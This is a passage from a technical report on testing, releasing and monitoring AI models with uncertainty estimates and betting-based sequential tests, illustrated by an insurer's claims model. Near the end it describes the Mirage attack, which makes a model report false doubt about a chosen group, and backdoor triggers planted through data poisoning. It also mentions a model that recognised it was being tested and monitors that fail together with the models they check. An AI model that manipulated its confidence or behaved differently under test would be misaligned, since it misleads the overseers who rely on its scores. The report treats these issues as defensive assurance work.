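The insurer approves the model when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 1.01 + 0.02 × 0.51 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher error rates the tester loses on average. If many testers each started with 1 and stopped at 20, and more than 5% of them got there, their average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible when the bet is fair or losing. So if the true error rate is 2% or higher, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the wealth. This result is called Ville's inequality, and this kind of wealth process is called an e-process.

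With no errors, the wealth reaches 20 after 302 decisions. Each error cancels the gain from about 68 correct decisions, so a model that errs on 1% of its decisions needs roughly 960 decisions on average. A larger bet reaches 20 sooner if there are no errors. At λ = 1, it takes 152 correct decisions, close to the 149 that the fixed test needs, but a single error removes 98% of the wealth. The tester can also run several bets of different sizes and average their wealth. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that this average is also valid evidence.

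Sequential tests also change which cases are worth labelling. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses bets to decide whether an update has made a language model more accurate, less accurate or neither. A second language model judges all the answers, and people label a few of them. Neyman allocation rarely selects answers that the judge is confident about, so each such label gets a large weight. A single label that contradicts the judge could then wipe out the tester's wealth, so the tester has to make small bets. In their experiments, Neyman allocation needed more labels when the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Zhou and colleagues instead label each case with a probability at least proportional to how far its result could fall below the judge's prediction. This needed fewer labels than any other method they tried.

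### Releasing a program after repeated attempts

Cho and Sun use an e-process for systems that write a program, test it, revise it and must decide when to hand it over. A wrong program gets a new chance to pass the tests at every attempt, so waiting for one high score is unsafe. Their rule works as follows:

1. The developers collect wrong programs from earlier tasks that nevertheless scored well on the available tests. There were 170 in the experiment.
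2. For each new program, they calculate p = (1 + number of collected scores at least as high) / 171.
3. A small p increases the wealth and a large p reduces it.
4. The system releases the program when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of releasing anything on a task the system can't solve. Otherwise it gives up after ten attempts.

The rule was tested on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems, with a small open model. The system had access to the results of 30 tests per task, and a program counted as correct if it passed 70 hidden ones. Of the collected wrong programs, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a program that passes all 30 gets p = 25/171, or 0.146, which multiplies the wealth by only about 1.56. On one task, the first program was wrong and all later ones were correct. The wealth was 0.95 after the first attempt, then rose to 1.48, 2.30 and so on,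 reaching 13.6 at the seventh attempt, above the limit of 10 for α = 10%.

The model never wrote a correct program for 30 of the tasks and wrote at least one for the other 148:

| Release rule | Releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the 148 solved tasks | Wrong programs among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth reaches 10 | 0% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Wealth reaches 20 | 0% | 74.3% | 0.9% |
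| Model's entropy is low | 76.7% | 78.4% | 12.1% |
| Test score is high and stable | 23.3% | 93.2% | 2.9% |

The guarantee holds only if, on an unsolvable task, the next score tends to be no higher than a random score from the collected wrong programs, whatever has happened so far. This is a strong assumption, and a model that keeps submitting the same flawed program can violate it. On one unsolved task, every attempt passed 29 of the 30 visible tests, and the wealth grew by 18.5% per attempt, reaching 5.5 after ten attempts. It would have passed 10 at the 14th attempt, so only the limit of ten attempts prevented a false release. The absence of false releases on 30 tasks is also limited evidence, since the 95% upper bound on their rate is 9.5%.

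### Promoting a policy from simulation to production

A robot's control policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is usually trained in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. But a policy that is safe in the simulator may be unsafe in reality. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that tests a new policy before it acts in reality, using only recordings of the safe policy already in use. Dejavu weights each recording by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded actions, divided by the same probability for the old policy. If the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the new one with 0.6, a recorded braking action gets a weight of 1.2. Over ten such actions, the weights multiply to about 6.2, so the method works best when the two policies are similar.

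A betting test then gives an upper bound on the expected value of the quantity being limited, such as the time the new policy spends in hazardous areas. Dejavu promotes the policy once this bound is within the limit. The allowed chance of error shrinks over successive tests, but the test after a promotion uses the same allowance as the one that passed.

The guarantee requires that the costs and the weights have known maximums, that the first policy is safe, and that nobody used the recordings to train or choose the new policy. The recordings must also be independent, and the real environment must not change. The quality of the simulator affects only how much data a test needs.

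Tangri and Calliess ran 20 trials on each of three benchmarks, allowing at most a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. Dejavu stayed within this 10% on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in production earned the most but often exceeded the safety limit. "Production" in these experiments was a second simulator, and even 20 trials without an unsafe deployment would only show that the chance of one is probably below 14%, which is looser than the 10% allowed. The insurer has an easier task, because its model's decisions don't affect which claims arrive next. It can run a new version on recent claims without reweighting them.

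### When another test is worth its cost

Suppose the model would decide 200,000 claims a year. Each automatic decision saves a €10 review, and each wrong one costs €500. After development tests, the insurer thinks there is an 80% chance that the error rate is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 3%. Using the model for a year would gain €1 million if the error rate is 1% and lose €1 million if it is 3%.

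A test of 1,500 decisions costs €30,000 if two assessors review each claim, and it delays release by a month. A model with a 3% error rate has almost no chance of passing. Compared with releasing at once, the test has these effects over the year:

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss avoided by stopping a bad model (20% × €1 million) | +€200,000 |
| Gain lost when a good model fails (80% × 8% × €1 million) | −€64,000 |
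| Labels | −€30,000 |
| One month's delay | −€61,000 |
| Total | +€45,000 |

With 50,000 decisions a year, every effect except the cost of labels falls to a quarter of its size, and the test loses the insurer about €11,000. If the insurer were already 95% sure that the model was good, this pass-or-fail test wouldn't pay even with free labels, because it would avoid an expected loss of €50,000 but give up €76,000 by failing good models.

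These calculations can help the insurer decide on tests beyond those it has promised. It still has to meet its own release requirement, and €500 may understate the harm a wrongful refusal does to a customer.

### Releasing in stages

Before full release, the insurer can run the model in shadow mode, where staff still decide every claim. Next, it can let the model decide a random 5% of the claims it would normally handle. If the real error rate were 10%, full release would produce about 385 wrong decisions a week, compared with 19 at this stage. Assessors can check all 192 automatic decisions from one week, which is enough to reveal a serious failure. The insurer can then raise the share as the audits accumulate.

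### What to watch after release

Once the model is in full use, the insurer could monitor it as follows:

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled audit of 100 random automatic decisions a week | Strong evidence of an error rate above 2% | Staff decide all claims until the insurer finds the cause |
| Share of claims the model declines | A change larger than chance explains | Check the software and label extra claims |
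| Distribution of confidence scores | A clear difference from the release test | Check the software and label extra claims |
| Confidence compared with audited accuracy | A clear gap, with errors still within the limit | Recalibrate, choose a new threshold and retest |
| Model, policy or scanning software | Any change | Return to shadow mode and retest |
| Repeated failure after repair | A second audit alarm | Withdraw the model |

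The share of declined claims is easy to track. With 5,000 claims a week and a normal share of 22%, chance alone rarely moves it by more than 1.2 percentage points. But a change of policy may not show up in unlabelled signals like this one, so they can't replace the audits.

A simple weekly limit on audit errors would cause too many false alarms. If the insurer raised the alarm at four errors in a week's 100 audits, a model with a 1% error rate would have a 62% chance of triggering at least one alarm a year. To avoid this, the insurer now bets against the hypothesis that the model is acceptable. Each wrong decision multiplies the wealth by 1.98 and each correct one by 0.98, and the insurer raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. While the error rate is at most 2%, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. If the rate rises to 10% at the start of monitoring, the alarm takes about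 60 audits on average, which is less than a week's worth. At 4% it takes about 380, or almost four weeks.

This alarm is slow after a long period without trouble, because the wealth has fallen close to zero and has to recover. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a similar delay in a monitor for calibration. The insurer can shorten the delay by restarting the bet every quarter. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 80 then keeps the chance of a false alarm in a year at 5%.

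*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that automates the response to shifts. It uses changes in the inputs, in the model's entropy and in its calibration to estimate which kind of shift has occurred. It also labels a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is within a set limit, the controller uses measures that take few resources, such as recalibration. Above the limit, it hands cases to people and, if necessary, restores an earlier version or retrains the model. In tests on medical and other images, the model almost never kept deciding cases while its error rate was too high.

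Under this rule, a lack of labels also stops the model. With a 2% limit, every claim would go to staff in any period with fewer than 149 labelled cases, even if the model had decided all of those cases correctly. Under the insurer's bet, the model instead keeps running until there is evidence of harm. That is reasonable for an insurer that can correct wrong payments later, but the stricter rule suits systems whose errors can injure people.

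### Monitoring selective risk continuously

The threshold can also change during use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, May 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose language model answers clinical questions and keeps learning every week. At most 5% of the answers it releases may fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and guideline citations.

Their method runs a separate bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds. A bet's wealth changes only on answers that would clear its threshold, rising when the answer passes a check and falling when it fails. The model uses the most lenient threshold whose bet has enough wealth. If the allowed chance of error is 5%, a single bet would need a wealth of at least 20, but because 15 bets share that chance, each needs at least 300. If no threshold qualifies, the model releases no answers.

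The observed failure rate never exceeded the limit in 480 simulated streams across eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions. In the main comparison, with limits between 5% and 25%, the model answered 53% of questions on average. The failure rate also stayed within looser limits in 100 runs based on five models that continued to learn. When the researchers arranged the questions to be as misleading as possible, the failure rate still stayed within the limit, but the model answered no questions in 9 of 16 settings.

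The proven bound is weaker than these results. It exceeds the chosen limit by a margin that shrinks only as more answers are released, and it holds only if the safe thresholds do not shift too much. Many streams were reshuffled versions of the same questions, so the 480 streams are not all independent tests. The method makes most sense when the check finishes after release, because an operator who already had the result could withhold a failed answer. The insurer has no automatic check for wrong decisions, so it would need labels from its assessors.

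### Why an update voids earlier evidence

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend treating each update as a repair and retesting the system, because earlier evidence about the system no longer applies when its model, prompts, documents or tools change. Sun and colleagues cite a data-analysis agent whose false positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78.0% when its developers replaced one Claude model with a smaller one.

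Even a narrow update can change a model's decisions outside the intended scope. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained language models to behave differently on a declared subject or rule, then compared their decisions before and after. With a common fine-tuning method, only 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions on other subjects, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong, although accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points.

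The insurer can measure such changes without labels by running both versions on the same claims. If the old version errs on at most 1.54% of its decisions, and the new version decides the same claims and changes at most 0.46% of the decisions, the new version's error rate is at most 2%. Finding no changed decisions in about 650 claims would establish the 0.46% bound at 95% confidence, though the two bounds together hold with only 90% confidence. Any claim that the old version declined and the new one decides also counts as a change. If more decisions change, the assessors can review those claims first, but the insurer needs a new release test.

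Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, warn that a cloud provider can update a model without notice and change how a customer's application behaves. An insurer that rents its model should ask for a fixed version and run a stored set of claims through it every night. If decisions change more than they normally do between identical runs, staff should take over until the insurer knows what the provider has changed.

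## What uncertainty estimates can and cannot support in a safety case

The insurer's decision record lists tests and their results, but a board member or regulator may still ask why passing those tests makes the model safe enough to use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power answer such questions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument is a tree with one main claim at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and evidence at the bottom.

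The insurer's main argument might be that letting the model decide typed claims with sharp scans does not expose customers to unacceptable harm. Evidence about uncertainty enters this argument in three places. The release test gave a 95% bound of 1.54%, which supports the conclusion that at most 2% of the model's decisions are wrong. The confidence scores act as a safeguard at runtime, because claims with low scores go to staff. Finally, the insurer has to judge how far to trust the argument, including whether the test claims were representative and the labels were correct.

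Safety cases are harder to build for AI systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases assume a system that engineers built to a specification and that fails in known ways. Developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it.

### Turning doubts into a probability

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to express trust in an argument as a number. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a small invented part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that if a new kind of AI-assisted attack appeared, the developer would take its model offline within seven days. This allowed one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for the developer to revise the safety case, and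 one for the shutdown.

Each of these three steps needs a piece of evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant, which makes six elements. The seventh is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt an element. For example, past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and managers under pressure may not follow a shutdown plan.

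Once every element has a probability Pᵢ, there are two ways to combine them:

- product: P = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ
- sum of doubts: P ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − Pᵢ)

The product is correct only if the elements are independent. Barrett and colleagues also assume independence for the sum of doubts, but this assumption is unnecessary because the chance that at least one element is false never exceeds the sum of each element's chance of being false.

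The illustrative probabilities for the three pieces of evidence were 60%, 90% and 80%. With some doubt about the assumptions as well, the product was about 20% and the sum of doubts gave a lower limit of zero. For this small fragment to reach 95%, each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3%. Similarly, if the insurer is 98% sure of its test result and 99% sure of each of five assumptions behind it, the sum of doubts gives a lower limit of only 93%.

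There are no data on how often managers ignore a shutdown plan that has never been used, so someone has to estimate the probability. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, to make such estimates in roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave their estimates, saw a summary of everyone's answers and revised them, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions that had already been resolved, the results were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated the probability of eight defeaters (possible reasons the safety argument could fail) from a published safety case template, and put seven of them between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

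Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake. Good calibration also doesn't show that the panel can distinguish likely defeaters from unlikely ones, and a range of 62% to 73% hardly separates the seven defeaters here.

Every extra claim also lowers the combined figure, so a more thorough argument looks less convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise using such figures mainly to compare arguments or to decide which doubt to investigate first. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. The hardest doubts to assess were about kinds of attack nobody has seen, because the method requires a risk assessment of each remaining doubt and nobody knows what the hazard is.

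A written argument also doesn't prove that the person who approves the system understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents have weakened the link between a written argument and the approver's understanding. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument and use it to make predictions, and that they write down what they don't understand. They devised tests of this understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone. The insurer could start by asking the responsible manager what would happen to the error rate if customers began to send blurrier scans.

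### No guarantee for each individual

A customer can't learn from the insurer's test how likely the decision on their own claim is to be wrong, because the test's 2% limit is an average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Prediction intervals that are right for 95% of all patients could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right more often for the others.

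Earlier work proved that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage for every possible patient. If the inputs are continuous, hardly any two patients are identical, so the data can't rule out that outcomes differ at one particular combination of age, history and symptoms. A method that guarantees 95% coverage even at that combination must give intervals there that are infinitely wide on average.

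Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to settle for a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet this guarantee is to use intervals that miss at most 0.5% of all patients. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, they make up at most 5% of it. But 99.5% intervals are much wider than 95% ones, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better.

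A tester can make a weaker guarantee by naming a limited set of groups in advance, such as patients similar to the one in question, and guaranteeing coverage for each group. The insurer can do this for car claims and storm claims if it pays for enough labels in each group. Its safety case may then state an error rate for typed car claims, but not for one customer's claim.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

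Developers often want to claim in a safety case that the system detects inputs unlike its training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether a detector can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if some procedure, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector, for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration.

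A system cannot learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if those inputs could be of any kind. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same input could be familiar or unfamiliar. For example, if an invoice could come from either a broker the insurer knows or a new one, the best guess depends on how many such invoices each broker sends, and the training data contains nothing about the new broker. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be impossible even without overlap, because the familiar examples are compatible with too many different boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

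Detectors nevertheless do well on some benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) suggest in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this may be because real data has helpful properties that the general theorem ignores. For example, suppose every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects few familiar ones. But nobody can say in advance how many are enough unless the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size.

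Detectors can still be useful despite these results, but a safety case has to specify which inputs its detector recognises. The insurer could test and defend the claim that its system detects forms in a foreign language, but not the broader claim that it detects any new kind of input.

### Certainty for lack of a concept

A classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained to distinguish cats from dogs. It may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the aeroplane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. The model's confidence reflects how clearly those features favour one class over the other, and doesn't measure whether the picture shows either animal.

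Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. A detector that measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In another experiment, they set thresholds on uncertainty scores so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average across 14 image models, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

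A language model trained on one collection of sentence pairs accepted over 95% of the pairs from a second collection at the same kind of threshold, which is no better than chance. The pairs in both collections test whether one sentence follows from another, so the model may have been confident on the second collection because it could answer correctly, which makes the result less alarming.

Common remedies helped only in part:

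| Remedy | What Li and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Bayesian methods and ensembles | With more familiar data, plausible models agree more, even on inputs unlike any of that data |
| A larger model | The largest still had over 5% error that no method using its features could remove |
| Training the model to be unsure about outliers | Accuracy on corrupted images fell by more than 10% |
| An extra class for "anything else" | After training on cups and skyscrapers, it caught bottles and cans but not hamsters |

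They concede that training on many classes generally improves detection, but point out that detection is often the wrong aim. A hospital, for example, would rather have a model that can read images from a new scanner than one that only flags them. The insurer's model could fail to detect forged invoices. If it never had to tell genuine invoices from forged ones in training, it may not have learned any feature that distinguishes them, so its confidence is not evidence that an invoice is genuine.

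### Runtime safeguards in medicine

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates could act as a safeguard in hospitals. The study trained models to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital, using data from their first 48 hours in intensive care. The data covered 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. The study kept certain groups out of training, such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy, and checked whether the models were less certain about them. The methods tested included temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several kinds of ensemble.

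Almost none of the uncertainty estimates worked. The models reliably recognised only one held-out group, newborns, who differed most from the other patients. A second test multiplied one measurement by factors of 10 to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. Most neural networks became more certain as the value became more extreme.

The first result needs careful interpretation because the study measured whether uncertainty revealed a group the model had never seen, not whether it revealed errors, and a model can be accurate for such a group. The second result is a clear failure of the safeguard, but a simple check of whether a blood pressure is physically possible would catch the error.

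Good results in other fields may not carry over to medicine. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compares 24 detection methods on medical images and concludes that the best methods for everyday photographs are probably not the best for hospitals.

Abstention has worked better for removing errors. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a model that classifies breast cancers into subtypes. Its accuracy was 78.7% on all cases, 93.9% on the half it was most certain about and 96.2% on the most certain 30%. The model was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 17.3%, but its scores ranked the cases well. In a separate test with one subtype left out of training, its average entropy was twice as high on that subtype as on familiar ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* also reports that abstention guided by an ensemble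 made the remaining predictions more reliable, including on images acquired differently from the training images.

A safety case can therefore credit abstention with the reduction in errors that testers measured under the stated conditions. That reduction may still be too small. At 30% coverage, the cancer model erred on 3.8% of the cases it kept, which would exceed the insurer's 2% limit.

### When model and monitor fail together

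Safety engineers often multiply the failure rates of a component and its backup to estimate how often both fail. Suppose the claims model is wrong on 8% of claims, and a separate monitor fails on 1%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.08% of claims. But if the monitor fails only on claims that the model also gets wrong, both fail on 1%, more than twelve times as many.

The monitor's failures are likely to overlap with the model's when the monitor uses the model's own outputs or features. If the model's features for a forged invoice are indistinguishable from those for a genuine one, any monitor that relies on the same features will miss the forgery too. Li and colleagues combined a feature-based monitor with one based on class probabilities, but the combination did not consistently outperform either one alone.

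A monitor is more likely to catch a model's errors if it uses information the model lacks. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, designed such a monitor for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian the camera missed, and trace its possible causes, including fog, poor light and speed. A Bayesian network combines these conditions with the uncertainty in the model and its data. While the car drives, sensors supply the current conditions, and the network computes how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. The car could then slow down in fog even if the detector is confident.

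A separate monitor can still fail together with the model if both rely on the same sensor. For example, a dirty camera can cause a car to miss a pedestrian and also misjudge the fog. The safety case should therefore report how often the model was wrong and the monitor gave no warning on the same test case. If such joint failures are rare, estimating their rate takes as many test cases as for any other equally rare failure.

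### Manipulated confidence

All these arguments assume that the confidence scores are honest, but an operator can train a model to report false doubt about a chosen group. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, call this attack Mirage. It trains the model normally on most people, but for the chosen group it pulls the probabilities towards

ε + (1 − ε)/C for the correct class, and (1 − ε)/C for each of the others,

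where C is the number of classes. With three possible decisions and ε = 0.15, the correct decision gets 43% and the other two 28% each. The decision stays correct, but every such claim falls below the threshold.

In one experiment, an attack targeted loan applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted money for home improvements. They made up 2.2% of the data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.8%, and overall calibration error rose only from 0.9% to 2.9%. But in the confidence range that the attack aimed for, confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points. An auditor should therefore check calibration in each confidence range separately.

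In the audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose, the auditor supplies reference cases and the provider gives a cryptographic proof of the scores without revealing its model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application but up to 333 seconds per image for the larger vision models, or almost four days for 1,000 images. The audit can miss the attack if the reference cases include too few people from the targeted group, and a random sample of 1,000 applicants would contain only about 22 of them. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be miscalibrated by accident.

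An attacker who tampers with the training data can also manipulate the model's confidence, either by planting a hidden trigger that makes the model confidently wrong or by causing so many abstentions that staff can't keep up. A failure rate measured on random claims doesn't predict how often the model will fail when someone chooses claims to make it fail. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument about who can alter the data and the inputs, and what they could gain.

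### Severity and behaviour under test

Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, regardless of how much harm its errors do. Suppose two models each decide 1,000 claims with 99% confidence and get ten wrong. One underpays ten customers by €50 each, while the other refuses ten valid claims for €50,000 each. Both are perfectly calibrated on these claims, but the first model's errors cost customers €500 and the second's cost them €500,000.

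The insurer can set a stricter threshold for large claims. If a review costs €10 and a wrong refusal €50,000, the model should decide alone only if its chance of error is below 0.02%. But then the insurer must show that decisions with a score of 99.98% are correct that often, which takes about 15,000 labelled claims at that level with no errors. Sending all large claims to staff would be easier.

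A general-purpose model may also behave differently in tests than in use if it recognises the test. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

### What authorities ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The insurance uses on the Act's list of high-risk systems are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the list probably doesn't cover a model that decides car and household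 claims.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for quantified limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data, and for monitoring of whether inputs stay within the operating domain. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which builds on this guidance.

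In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software. It recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, and separately for relevant groups of patients. The recommendations are not binding.

None of these texts requires calibrated uncertainty estimates. An accuracy figure with a confidence interval describes the tester's uncertainty about the failure rate, and a manufacturer can supply it for a model that gives no confidence scores. DIN SPEC 92005 addresses calibration, but its use is voluntary. If the insurer's safety case depends on abstention, the insurer has to set its own standard for the confidence scores and show that they meet it.
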